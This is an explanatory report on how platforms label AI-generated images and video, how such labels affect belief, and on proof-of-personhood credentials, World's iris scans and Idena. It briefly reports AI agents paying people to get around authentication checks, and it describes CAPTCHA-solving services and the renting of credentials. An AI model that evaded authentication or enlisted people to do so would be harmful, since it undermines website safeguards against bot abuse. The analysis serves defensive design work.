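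*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test since the EU's rules took effect in August 2026. On 21 September, the researchers used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted all 17 on Instagram, TikTok and X, and also posted the eight videos on YouTube. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. The researchers also downloaded copies where they could, to see which marks remained.

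| Platform | Share labelled, Indicator, March 2026 | Share labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Metadata in downloaded copies, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% | Mostly gone |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% | Original mostly gone, but TikTok adds its own, including Content Credentials |
| YouTube | About half | 63% | Content Credentials in some copies |
| X | Not tested | 41% | Mostly gone |
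| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |

The two audits used different files, so small differences between them mean little, but Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% is too large to dismiss for that reason. When the original files carried watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's checkers can detect, the checkers still detected them in the downloaded copies. The second platform could therefore still identify a re-uploaded clip if it checked for the watermark, but TikTok lists only its own AI effects and C2PA metadata as signals it reads.

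### Posts already in circulation

Upload tests use fresh, unaltered files. To see how platforms treat ordinary posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 in late August and examined 500 by hand. Of these, 400 came from searches for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump". The researchers identified 43 of the 400 as deepfakes, and only 14 of those (33%) carried a platform's AI label. Deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

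That 33% is a rough figure because it rests on 43 posts, and the researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if they could see clear signs of it. They probably missed some of the most convincing AI-generated posts, since five posts in which they saw no clear signs carried an AI label.

Credentials are even rarer on ordinary websites. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports on an automated crawl that had found a C2PA manifest in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) by July 2026. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own website. Thirteen passed validation, one had an expired certificate, and one had changed after signing, which typically happens when a website's delivery network recompresses an image. OpenAI, IPTC, Adobe and Canva signed the manifests, and no camera maker signed any. The crawl can't show how many of the other 6,830 images once had a manifest and lost it.

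Viewers who see no label could try a detector. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies with popular AI generators. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven companies appeared to have none, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator.

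### What platforms gain and lose

Some of these failures are technical. Two of the 17 files in the September test had only a visible logo and no machine-readable mark, but they account for at most 7 of the 23 unlabelled uploads. In at least 16 cases, the platform received a file with a mark that free tools could read and still didn't label it. Discarding metadata is also largely a choice, since TikTok attaches new credentials after compression.

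Platforms have commercial reasons to label AI content poorly. They earn money from engagement, and Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which people engaged less with content labelled as AI. Several platforms also run their own AI generators, so a label that puts viewers off would hurt their own products. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally.

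Labels can also anger the people who make the content. Meta introduced a "Made with AI" label in May 2024, and many creators were surprised when it soon appeared on posts with only minor AI edits. Meta then changed the wording to "AI info", as Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* recounts. The new wording is fairer to a photographer who used AI to remove a lamp post, but it tells viewers less about a picture that is entirely fake.

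Platforms that label AI content gain some protection from regulators and some trust from users, who say they want to know what is AI-generated. The EU's Digital Services Act suggests prominent labels for deepfakes but doesn't strictly require them. Labelling improved most between March and September 2026, when the new laws took effect. That timing suggests that legal pressure mattered more than any technical advance, although the audits can't prove it.

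YouTube promises in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) that a label alone won't affect a video's recommendations or earnings, which removes one reason for creators to hide their use of AI. Since May 2026, YouTube has also labelled realistic AI videos that its own software detects. Creators can remove this label if they think it is wrong, but they can't remove one based on C2PA metadata showing that the video is fully AI-generated.

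Instagram has turned to penalising creators who fail to label realistic AI images and videos. On 2 December 2026 it announced that they would lose their place in its recommendations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Suppose a label reduces a creator's views by 10% and exclusion from recommendations reduces them by 60%. Hiding the AI then brings more views on average only if Instagram catches fewer than one in six unlabelled posts. It probably catches far more than that when the marks are intact, but perhaps not when someone has removed them. The company concedes that its systems will make mistakes and lets creators ask for a review.

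### Whether people notice labels and what they do next

Many AI labels are easy to miss. In the August sample, only 60% of those on Instagram and 82% on YouTube were visible without opening the post's description. People also rarely click on the labels. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports over 1 trillion views of the "AI info" label on Instagram in 29 days of October 2024, and over 60 million clicks or other actions, or roughly one for every 17,000 views. These figures don't show how many people noticed the label, because a "view" means only that it appeared on a screen, and people can read it without clicking.

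Labels have an effect in experiments, where they have less competition for people's attention. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some participants also saw a small banner below the image. Even in this setting, some said they had overlooked it at first.

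In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, which would move an average viewer from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th. "Manipulated" reduced belief by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23. The second experiment varied the wording more systematically, and the effects differed less. Telling people that AI had generated the image reduced belief by 0.18 on average, and warning that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.14. A label with both messages reduced belief the most, by 0.34.

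The wording mattered more for sharing. "AI-generated" alone had no clear effect on whether people said they would share the post in either experiment, whereas "Manipulated" and "False" made them less willing. This is probably because "AI-generated" describes how someone made a picture and doesn't imply that anything is wrong with it. But it is the only one of these labels that a platform can apply just by reading a mark, since somebody has to check a post's claim before calling it misleading.

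Text labels seem to work in much the same way. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) showed an article to a representative sample of UK adults and found that an AI label made it seem less accurate but had few wider effects.

### Undeserved trust in unlabelled content

Every post in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues was both AI-generated and misleading, so the experiments couldn't show how labels affect other content. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), 1,354 people judged news posts that combined true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. Labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images, as intended. But participants also treated labels about an image's origin as evidence of whether the claim was true. The labels made them more likely to believe false claims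 with unlabelled, human-made photographs, and less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images.

Researchers call this extra trust in unlabelled content implied authenticity. Earlier research found a similar effect with fact-check warnings, which make posts without a warning seem more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the fact-check effect persists after researchers explain how the warnings work, so teaching people what a missing AI label means may not be enough.

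A missing label justifies a little more trust in a post. In the August sample, about 11% of the posts from searches on sensitive topics were deepfakes. Labelled posts made up about 9% of the total, and about 8% of the remaining posts were still deepfakes.

### Influence after a warning

A label can also fail when people notice it and believe it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed participants a video of a fictional local official admitting to a bribe. Among those who saw a deepfake version without a warning, 86% judged him guilty and cited the video as a reason. A warning that this particular video was a deepfake reduced the figure to 47%. In a control group that saw the video with background noise hiding the confession, it was 10%. Across three experiments, about half of the people who were warned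 and agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to judge the person guilty.

The groups in the experiment just described were small, with 34 to 48 people each. Some participants may also have treated the confession as part of a story in which the official really was corrupt. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran a larger test with 1,250 people and a deepfake video of a witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning again weakened the video's influence without eliminating it. Clark and Lewandowsky also worked on this study, and its case was also fictional, so it is only partly independent support.

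News coverage of another experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) reports that deepfakes reduced support for politicians among viewers who suspected a fake, and that fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. So a label is a poor substitute for preventing or removing a deepfake that could ruin someone's reputation.

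### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes also help people deny genuine evidence. Once everyone knows that AI can fake a video, a politician caught on camera can claim that the recording was made with AI. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from calling true stories misinformation, in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians and then read invented responses. Politicians who made the false claim kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The claim worked against written reports but largely failed against video. The researchers collected their data before convincing AI video was common, so the video result may no longer hold.

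Clark and Lewandowsky also tested their deepfake warning on genuine video. With the warning, the share of participants who found the official guilty because of the real video fell from 90% to 66%. In a later experiment with a different video, it fell only from 83% to 79%, a difference that could be due to chance. A false warning can therefore weaken real evidence, though not reliably. A general reminder that deepfakes exist also made people less sure of the official's guilt, but didn't make them more likely to call the video fake.

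People may disbelieve genuine evidence even if nobody is deliberately lying. Early in the war between Israel and Hamas, a photograph of a charred body circulated online, and some observers dismissed it as AI-generated. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* reports that several experts thought it was probably real, but by then the doubts had spread widely. Detectors that assess images without a mark can add to such doubts. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sources, ran 15 authentic photographs related to the US-Iran war through five detectors. One labelled six of them AI-generated, another labelled three fake, and two made no mistakes.

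Marks could reduce the liar's dividend if nearly all AI content carried a label. Suppose viewers see an unlabelled video that damages a politician, and before checking for a label they thought it equally likely to be real or AI-generated. If platforms labelled 95% of AI videos, the missing label would lower the chance that this one was AI to about 5%. If they labelled only 33%, the share Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes on sensitive topics, the chance would fall only to 40%, and the politician could plausibly say that the platform had missed it. Even with 95% labelling, the true chance would be higher than 5%, because anyone faking a scandal would try to remove the marks first.

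At present, labels probably increase the liar's dividend more than they reduce it. They remind people that fakes are common, and each wrong label on a real video gives liars an example to cite when they dismiss other real videos as fake.

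## How could someone prove they are human without saying who they are?

Some fake accounts never publish anything that a mark or label could expose. Someone who controls a thousand of them can make a genuine message look popular by having each one repost it. To prevent this, a website has to check its visitors rather than their content. For about twenty years, many sites have relied on CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as distorted letters or grids of photographs that people were supposed to find easy and computers hard.

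### Why puzzles no longer prove much

CAPTCHAs have long been cheap to bypass. By 2010, sellers offered human labour to solve them for as little as $1 per thousand (Porcelli, 2026, *Clear Human Web*). Software has since taken over much of that work. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial solving services, which charge between $0.10 and $5 per thousand puzzles. The services had a 100% success rate against puzzle-based defences.

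The same services succeeded only 23% of the time on average against reCAPTCHA v3, the most common defence in the study. reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visitor a score between 0 and 1 based on signals about their browser, account and behaviour, without showing a puzzle. A high score means the visitor resembles an established user, which is not the same as being human. Ousat and colleagues also warn that attackers can acquire any signal that ordinary people can supply without effort.

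Puzzles still stop some AI agents that browse the web by themselves. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), the best agents trailed people by 53 percentage points. *HLL* (2026) found eight frontier models still unreliable, especially when the website also checked the actions that led to an answer. But people may not keep this advantage. Porcelli cites a study in which a solver that learns from experience recovered from each new defence within months. Making the puzzles harder would also shut out more people.

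Many websites use CAPTCHAs only to make abuse unprofitable, so they can tolerate a few bots. But at $3 per thousand solved puzzles, 10,000 accounts cost $30.

### What a personhood credential promises

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and Harvard, assumed that AI systems could not pass for people offline or break the best cryptography. Enrolment therefore has to involve the physical world at some stage, even if only through a passport that the holder once had to appear in person to get. The issuer also needs a way to replace its cryptographic algorithms in case they are broken.

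The proposal requires a credential limit and unlinkability. Under the credential limit, an issuer gives each person at most one credential. The credential either expires or requires regular checks that the original holder still has it. Unlinkability means that a visitor shows a website only that they hold a valid credential and, if they agree, that nobody has used it there before. Nobody can use the credential to connect a person's visits to different websites or trace those visits to the person, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records.

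If there were no limit on how many credentials each person could get, one person could collect a thousand and pose as a thousand people. The credentials also need to be unlinkable, because otherwise they could be used to track everything their holders did online.

### From enrolment to the first post

Suppose a nurse wants to write anonymously about conditions at her hospital, on a forum that allows each person one account. One of the designs that Adler and colleagues sketch would work like this:

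1. **Enrolment.** The nurse shows the issuer her passport. The issuer checks that it is genuine and that nobody has enrolled with it before, then records its number as used.
2. **Issuance.** Her phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The issuer lets her add one public key to its list of valid keys, without recording which passport it belongs to. The secret key stays on her phone.
3. **Use.** The forum asks for proof that she is a person. Her phone proves that it holds the secret key for one of the public keys on the list, without showing which. It also gives the forum a pseudonym, which will be the same every time she uses this forum.

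Because the issuer keeps so little information, a lost credential is harder to replace. If the nurse loses her phone, the issuer can't tell which key to cancel. If it gives her a new key anyway, both keys are valid. Making keys expire sooner limits the damage, but she then has to enrol more often.

### How a phone proves something without revealing it

The phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend says that their colours differ. He puts them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, shows them again and asks his friend whether he swapped them. A friend who saw no difference would have to guess, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 right answers, the man can be confident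 that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

Phones do something similar with arithmetic. In a toy system that keeps only remainders after division by 23, the nurse's secret key is 7. Her public key is the remainder of 2^7, which is 13. Her phone picks a random number, say 5, and sends the forum the remainder of 2^5, which is 9. The forum replies with a random challenge, say 3. The phone calculates 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this system, so the phone divides 26 by 11 and sends the remainder, 4. The forum then checks that 2^4 and 9 × 13^3 leave the same remainder after division by 23. Both leave 16, so it accepts the proof.

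The forum can't work out the 7 from the answer, because it doesn't know which random number the phone added. With numbers this small, it could find the 7 by trial and error, but real systems use numbers far too large for that. Someone without the secret key could prepare an answer to one challenge in advance, but they can't predict which challenge will come.

This version would single out the nurse, because it proves that the phone holds the secret key for one particular public key. To hide her among everyone on the list, the phone gives a real answer for its own key and fakes the answers for all the others. The rules of the proof allow it to fake every answer except one, and the forum cannot tell which one is real.

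### One secret, a different pseudonym for each site

If the phone revealed nothing more, the nurse could open a hundred accounts without the forum detecting that they belonged to the same person. The phone therefore hashes the secret key together with the site's name, which might produce 5b2f for the forum and e09a for a dating site. This number, called a nullifier, serves as the nurse's pseudonym on that site. The zero-knowledge proof also shows that the phone calculated 5b2f correctly, so she can't invent a new one.

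If someone tries to open a second account with the pseudonym 5b2f, the forum refuses. If the nurse breaks the rules, the forum can ban 5b2f without learning who she is. The dating site sees only the pseudonym e09a, so the two sites find no match when they compare their lists. The issuer can't connect the pseudonyms either, because it never had the secret key.

The secret has to be hard to guess. If the phone hashed a nine-digit passport number instead, anyone could try all one billion possibilities and see which one produced 5b2f. A random key avoids this, but a banned user could report their phone lost, get a new key and return under a new pseudonym. *SyRA* describes a scheme in which several parties jointly turn an existing identity number into a hard-to-guess key unique to that person. In principle, someone who enrolled again would get the same key and remain banned.

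Other clues, such as her internet address, browser or writing style, can still reveal who the nurse is. The proof also hides her only among the people enrolled with the same issuer. If that issuer serves a single country, the proof reveals to the forum which country she comes from.

### Establishing that someone is one unique person

The cryptography protects the issuer's list but can't ensure that it is correct. If an issuer enrols the same person ten times, the forum will accept all ten credentials. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) pose this problem as "Who verifies the verifier?" in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*

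Government documents are a convenient basis for personhood credentials because states have already checked most people's identities. Many passports contain a chip with signed data, which is much harder to fake than a photograph of the document. The credential's issuer needn't be a government, since *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation* presents a way to build anonymous credentials from existing documents. The usual weakness is that many people have no documents to use. Adler and colleagues put the number without official identification at around 850 million. Documents also don't always match people one to one, since someone with two nationalities may hold two passports, and a government can issue documents to people who don't exist.

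Biometric systems, such as World's iris scans, compare a newcomer's body with the records of everyone already enrolled. Nearly everyone has an iris or a fingerprint to scan, but false matches become more likely as enrollment grows. If two different people's scans match by mistake once in a billion comparisons, a newcomer has a 1% chance of being falsely rejected when 10 million people are enrolled, and a 63% chance when a billion are. People also can't replace their irises if the data leaks, and they have to trust the scanner. *BioBind* (2026) addresses a less obvious problem, which is ensuring that the duplicate check, the stored record and the credential all come from the same scan.

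An issuer can hold gatherings in many towns at the same hour and give everyone present one credential. Nobody can be in two places at once, so the issuer doesn't need documents or scans. But people who are ill, at work or far from a town miss out, and the issuer has to repeat the event when credentials expire. A dishonest organiser can also hand out extra credentials.

In a vouching system, existing members confirm that a newcomer is real. This can include people without documents and needs no central authority. Vouching is good evidence that someone exists but poor evidence that they haven't enrolled before, because a person's colleagues and neighbours could each vouch for them without knowing about the other credential. A group of friends could also vouch for people they made up. Adler and colleagues suggest that vouching may resist fraud best when combined with another method, such as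 biometrics, though many people choose vouching to avoid a scan.

### Tokens from Europe's identity wallets

EU countries are due to offer their residents a free digital identity wallet in December 2026. Each wallet holds identity data that must be unique within the country that issued it. The wallets could provide a very large list of unique people, but the nurse can't just show hers to the forum, because websites could recognise the same data on each visit and every website that asked for it would have to register under EU rules.

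Porcelli proposes putting a single registered issuer between the wallet and the websites. The wallet shows its data to the issuer, which signs a limited number of tokens without seeing them, and the browser spends one token to open a session on a website. The tokens rely on blind signatures, which work with the toy RSA keys that signed the school's notice. There, the public key was 33 and 3, the secret key was 7, and the signature on 4 was 16. Suppose the nurse's phone now makes up a token, 4. The phone picks a secret number, 2, raises it to the 3rd power and multiplies the token by the result, which gives 32. The issuer signs 32, which happens to give 32 again. The phone divides that by 2 and gets 16, a valid signature on 4. The issuer has seen neither 4 nor 16, so it can't recognise the token when the nurse spends it.

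Most of the technology for this already exists, but tokens give a website less control than pseudonyms do. If the forum bans the nurse, she can return with another token that nothing connects to the first. People can also get around the limit on tokens, because the issuer counts them against a pseudonym that the wallet creates, and current wallet designs let people delete that pseudonym and create another. Porcelli notes that the EU's technical plans call for a limit on such pseudonyms but don't yet support one.

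### Formal definitions and vouching between people

*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) turns these promises into formal definitions. It covers authenticated personhood, unlinkability across contexts, and resistance to Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many. Following a standard method in cryptography, it compares a real system with an imaginary one run by a perfectly honest referee. Roughly, the referee knows who everyone is, enforces the limits and passes on only what each person has chosen to prove. The real system is secure if an attacker can do no more harm to it than to the imaginary one. This gives designers a more precise property to prove than "privacy-preserving", which can mean many things.

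The framework also adds a second type of credential, which people give each other. A personhood credential shows that the nurse is one unique person, but not that anyone has reason to trust her. A relationship credential can record that a colleague has met her and vouches for her. In a demonstration described in Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action*, two programmers, Alice and Bob, meet at an event and sign credentials for each other. Alice later shows the credential Bob signed and her own personhood credential to gain access to a software project. Reed, Gore and Montgomery proposed using such credentials to vet contributors to Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, in *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (October 2026).

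A proof of security covers the cryptography but not the people who use it. Bob may misjudge Alice, and a patient attacker can earn his trust before doing any damage.

### A person enrolled, but who is typing?

A personhood credential shows that a person enrolled and that someone or something now has access to their secret key, but not that a person is typing. The nurse could let an AI agent write all her posts, and the forum would receive the same valid proof. Porcelli accepts this and aims only to limit how many visitors one person can appear to be.

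She could also rent out her credential. Suppose a company wants 10,000 accounts on the forum to promote a useless food supplement. If the forum relies on CAPTCHAs, getting the puzzles solved costs $30 in total. If it requires credentials, and holders charge $30 each to open an account and hand it over, the accounts cost $300,000. The company also has to find 10,000 willing people, any of whom might expose the scheme.

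Whether this stops the company depends on what each account earns. At $5 per account, it would make almost $50,000 with CAPTCHAs but lose $250,000 with credentials. A scammer who expected $500 per account would still pay, and so might a government that wanted to influence an election. But the forum can ban each pseudonym it catches, so these buyers would have to keep renting credentials. The operators of the romance-baiting scams could avoid the rent by forcing their workers to enrol, but on a dating site that allowed one profile per person, each worker could run only one profile instead of dozens.

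The real price could be well below $30. Porcelli cites a marketplace where AI agents offer people a median of $25 for tasks that include getting around authentication checks. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman studied an experiment in which verified people could earn as little as $2 to $14 every few weeks (*The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, 2024). Even for those sums, operators found it worthwhile to control other people's accounts, and at best they paid the account holders for continuing access to their secret keys.

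Adler and colleagues expect scarcity to keep the price of credentials high, because people who sell their only credential lose the use of it. Pseudonyms weaken this argument, because someone who never visits a forum loses nothing by renting out their place there, and they could earn $30 by renting out places on ten websites at $3 each. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) states more generally that the guarantees hold only to the extent that nobody can resell, share or automatically generate the credentials.

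Porcelli describes two designs that could make renting out a credential riskier. One reveals the owner of a credential used too often, and the other lets a customer steal the seller's secret. Neither is part of any standard. IPTF's *Resilient Plural Identity* describes a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, to make each extra identity more expensive than the last, so that holding N identities costs about N². If one cost $1, three would cost $9 and 10,000 would cost $100 million. This would let people keep a few separate pseudonyms, but it wouldn't prevent renting, because 10,000 people with one identity each would pay only $1 apiece.

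### Exclusion, power and anonymity

A website that requires a credential shuts out everyone who can't get one. Refugees may lack documents, and older people may struggle with the technology. Adler and colleagues reply that issuers can use different methods, and that websites can reserve the credential for optional features. They add that 3.3 billion people have no official digital identity for online transactions, and that personhood credentials could be easier for them to get than an official digital identity. That would help only if websites accepted the issuers that serve those people, but a website worried about fraud may prefer issuers with stricter checks.

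Issuers would also gain power over who counts as a person online. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create them for people who don't exist. Adler and colleagues recommend audits and a choice of several issuers. Having several issuers would loosen the limit on accounts per person, since a forum that accepts ten issuers may give one person ten accounts. They consider this acceptable because ten accounts are far less dangerous than ten thousand. With the European wallets, a choice of issuers would not protect people much against the state, because every issuer would depend on identity data that the state can revoke. If the state revoked the nurse's data, she could use her remaining tokens but couldn't get more.

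A voluntary credential may not stay voluntary once people without one look suspicious. Adler and colleagues see this suspicion as an advantage when it exposes AI agents with no accountable owner, but they concede that people may also dismiss what unverified humans write, or even call it disinformation. They suggest keeping the credential optional for basic services, and they ask whether websites that are barred from demanding government ID should also be barred from demanding a credential based on it. Without such a law, the credential stays optional only if websites choose not to require it, and a quick anonymous check would be much easier for them to demand than a passport.

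People may also speak less freely if they fear that someone could trace their posts, even if the cryptography works. Adler and colleagues answer that websites overrun by bots might otherwise demand passports or real names, which would be much worse for privacy. That is a good argument where the alternative is an identity check, but not where a forum now lets anyone post without one. The credential also creates a new risk for the nurse, because anyone who seizes her phone and extracts the secret key can recalculate her pseudonym for every website and use a website's records to find her account. She could delete the key to protect herself, but then she could no longer prove that the account is hers.

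## What happened when proof of personhood was tried?

The best-known attempt to give every person a single credential is World, which launched as Worldcoin in July 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded it, and the company Tools for Humanity builds its technology. According to Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*, people join by downloading an app and then visiting an Orb, a sphere that photographs their face and irises. If they pass, they get a credential called a World ID. In many countries they have also received WLD, the project's cryptocurrency.

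### From the Orb to the phone

The Orb first has to check for a living person rather than a photograph or a mask. Tools for Humanity lists thermal, infrared and 3D sensors among its defences against fraud. The Orb then converts its iris image into an iris code, a string of 12,800 bits in the system that *Large-Scale MPC* (2024) describes.

The software looks for duplicates by counting how many bits differ between a newcomer's code and each stored code. Comparing hashes would not reveal a duplicate, because two scans of the same eye rarely produce exactly the same code. Codes from two different eyes differ in about half their bits, as two long series of coin tosses would, while codes from the same eye differ in far fewer. If a newcomer's code is too close to any stored code, the newcomer fails the check.

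The software also tries 31 slightly rotated versions of the code, in case the person tilted their head, and another precaution doubles the number of searches to 62. With 17.9 million people enrolled, each newcomer requires about 1.1 billion comparisons. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) gives a top speed of 50 million comparisons a second, so the check would take around 22 seconds.

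World used to keep the codes in a single database. It now splits each code into fragments and gives them to separate organisations. Suppose part of a code is the number 5 and three organisations share it. Two of them get random numbers, 19 and 8. The third gets 1, because 19 + 8 + 1 = 28, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 23. No organisation can learn anything about the 5 from its own fragment. If the organisations also hold fragments of a second number, each can add its two fragments to get a fragment of the sum. More elaborate versions of this method let them work out how far apart two codes are without seeing either one.

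Crowdfund Insider names the software company Nethermind and three universities as participants in the computation, and Biometric Update reports that neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation takes part. Tools for Humanity says that the Orb deletes its data after the scan and that an encrypted copy stays on the user's phone. The phone also holds the secret key the user needs to prove personhood to a website.

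The published protocol assumes that most of the organisations are honest and that even the dishonest ones calculate correctly. *BioBind* points out that correct calculations aren't enough to stop someone registering twice. If a person visited two Orbs at almost the same moment, and both searches used a copy of the database from before either visit, both could correctly report that the person was new. *BioBind* analyses the published design and doesn't audit the running service, so World may already prevent this.

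### How many people have a World ID, and what it is good for

About 17.9 million people had signed up for World by April 2026, according to a company figure reported in Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), which no outsider has audited. Fortune (2025) reported a company figure of about 13 million in June 2025. World originally planned to verify a billion people, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026). At its pace between June 2025 and April 2026, that would take about 170 more years. Only about 1.1 million of the users were in North America, so an American website that required an Orb scan would turn away nearly all its visitors.

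The figures for actual use are worse. World said in an April 2026 press release that people had used World ID more than 450 million times. The same month, the product chief of Tools for Humanity gave the number as 150 million, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*. That is 25 or 8 uses per person in almost three years, depending on the figure. The press release doesn't define a use, so neither number shows how often an outside website relied on the credential.

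World announced several partnerships in April, at very different stages.

| Company | What World ID does there | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tinder | Adds a "verified human" badge to a dating profile | Available in some countries, including Japan and the US |
| Zoom | Checks the person on camera against their Orb photograph | Open to business customers since 18 October 2026 |
| Docusign | Lets people who sign a document show that they are human | A test, as of April 2026 |
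| Okta | Would help websites check that a human stands behind an AI agent | A planned product with a waiting list, as of April 2026 |

Tinder offered five free profile promotions to users who got the badge, which suggests that the badge alone had little appeal. A badge can also mean different things on different services, because World offers three levels of proof (a selfie, a government document or an Orb scan) and each company chooses which to require. A selfie is much weaker evidence than an Orb scan that the holder has only one account.

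The Zoom product is the most developed of the four, but its first users are a poor test of demand. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, notes that two of its five initial design partners, Bain Capital and Pantera Capital, have ties to WLD, a token that Pantera and Bain Capital's crypto arm have both bought. Their purchases included tokens from the sale that Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, describes as funding World ID's expansion. No bank was named as a customer at the launch of a wider package for banks.

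Tools for Humanity began laying off staff in June 2026, as TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026) also reported. InternetUA adds that the heads of information security and of legal affairs and privacy had left in the preceding months. People who hand over an iris scan depend for decades on whoever holds those two jobs, though executive departures are common at any company.

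### Why regulators stopped the scans

The payments that helped World recruit users also caused it legal problems. Data protection laws generally require consent to be freely given, and several authorities decided that people who let an Orb scan them in exchange for cryptocurrency had not consented freely. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ruled that the project had obtained consent through inducement and ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there. That October, the Philippine privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order and called the token incentives "undue influence", Torpey reports. Brazil's data protection authority took the narrower step of prohibiting payment for scans in January 2025 and rejected the company's appeal the following month.

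In May 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered the project to stop scanning because collecting images of faces and irises was "unnecessary and excessive". That objection would still apply if the project dropped the payments.

Spain acted first in the EU. In March 2024 its data protection agency, the AEPD, suspended the scans under Article 66(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets national authorities take temporary measures in urgent cases. By then the Orbs had scanned about 400,000 people in Spain, according to Biometric Update. Letslaw, a Spanish law firm, lists the agency's reasons: the company gave people too little information, collected data from minors and did not let users withdraw consent. The National Court upheld the suspension, and in June the company promised to stay out of Spain while the German authority finished its investigation.

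World planned to return to Barcelona in February 2026. Days before the relaunch, the AEPD formally warned the company that the scans could violate the GDPR. According to PPC Land, the warning was neither a fine nor a finding that the company had broken the law.

The German case matters most in the EU because the company's European headquarters are in Bavaria, so the Bavarian data protection authority (BayLDA) is the lead regulator. BayLDA reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation under Article 32 of the GDPR, which covers security, for storing iris codes as plain text from July 2023 to May 2024 (BayLDA, 2025). It also ordered the foundation to erase the codes collected up to 13 December 2024 if it still uses them to check newcomers. According to BayLDA's German press release, the company must also offer a proper deletion procedure and obtain explicit consent for some steps (BayLDA, 2024).

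The company replied that the decision concerned practices it had already dropped, according to Biometric Update. That is a fair answer to the reprimand, since the plain-text storage ended seven months before the decision, but a weaker one to the erasure order, which covers codes collected until the week before the decision. The company also announced that it would sue. A lawsuit can delay the erasure for a long time, because the foundation's one-week deadline starts only when the decision becomes final.

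Deleting users' data makes it hard for any system to enforce a limit of one credential per person. If a user had their iris code erased and then visited an Orb again, no stored code would match and they would get a new World ID. World could cancel the old ID, but a banned user could still return with the new one, as they could with a credential issued to replace one on a lost phone. Tools for Humanity says that splitting the codes anonymises them, which would put them outside the GDPR. But the system can still use the fragments to recognise a returning person, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "anonymous".

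### Hired humans on Idena

Idena, a much smaller network, launched in August 2019 and required no documents or scans. Every one to three weeks, all its members logged in at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six puzzles by choosing which order of pictures told a sensible story. Nobody could solve many sets at once, so hardly anyone could keep more than one account. Members who passed earned cryptocurrency. Siddarth and colleagues reported that Idena had validated 4,012 identities by 2020, but wondered whether its puzzles would withstand advances in AI.

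*Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that Idena's puzzles kept bots out until at least May 2022. Idena's designers also made buying an account risky. The network locked 20% of each member's earnings, and a seller could destroy the account after the sale by withdrawing that money. Organisers therefore hired people instead of buying their accounts. These people solved the puzzles themselves, while the organisers held their secret keys and collected the rewards.

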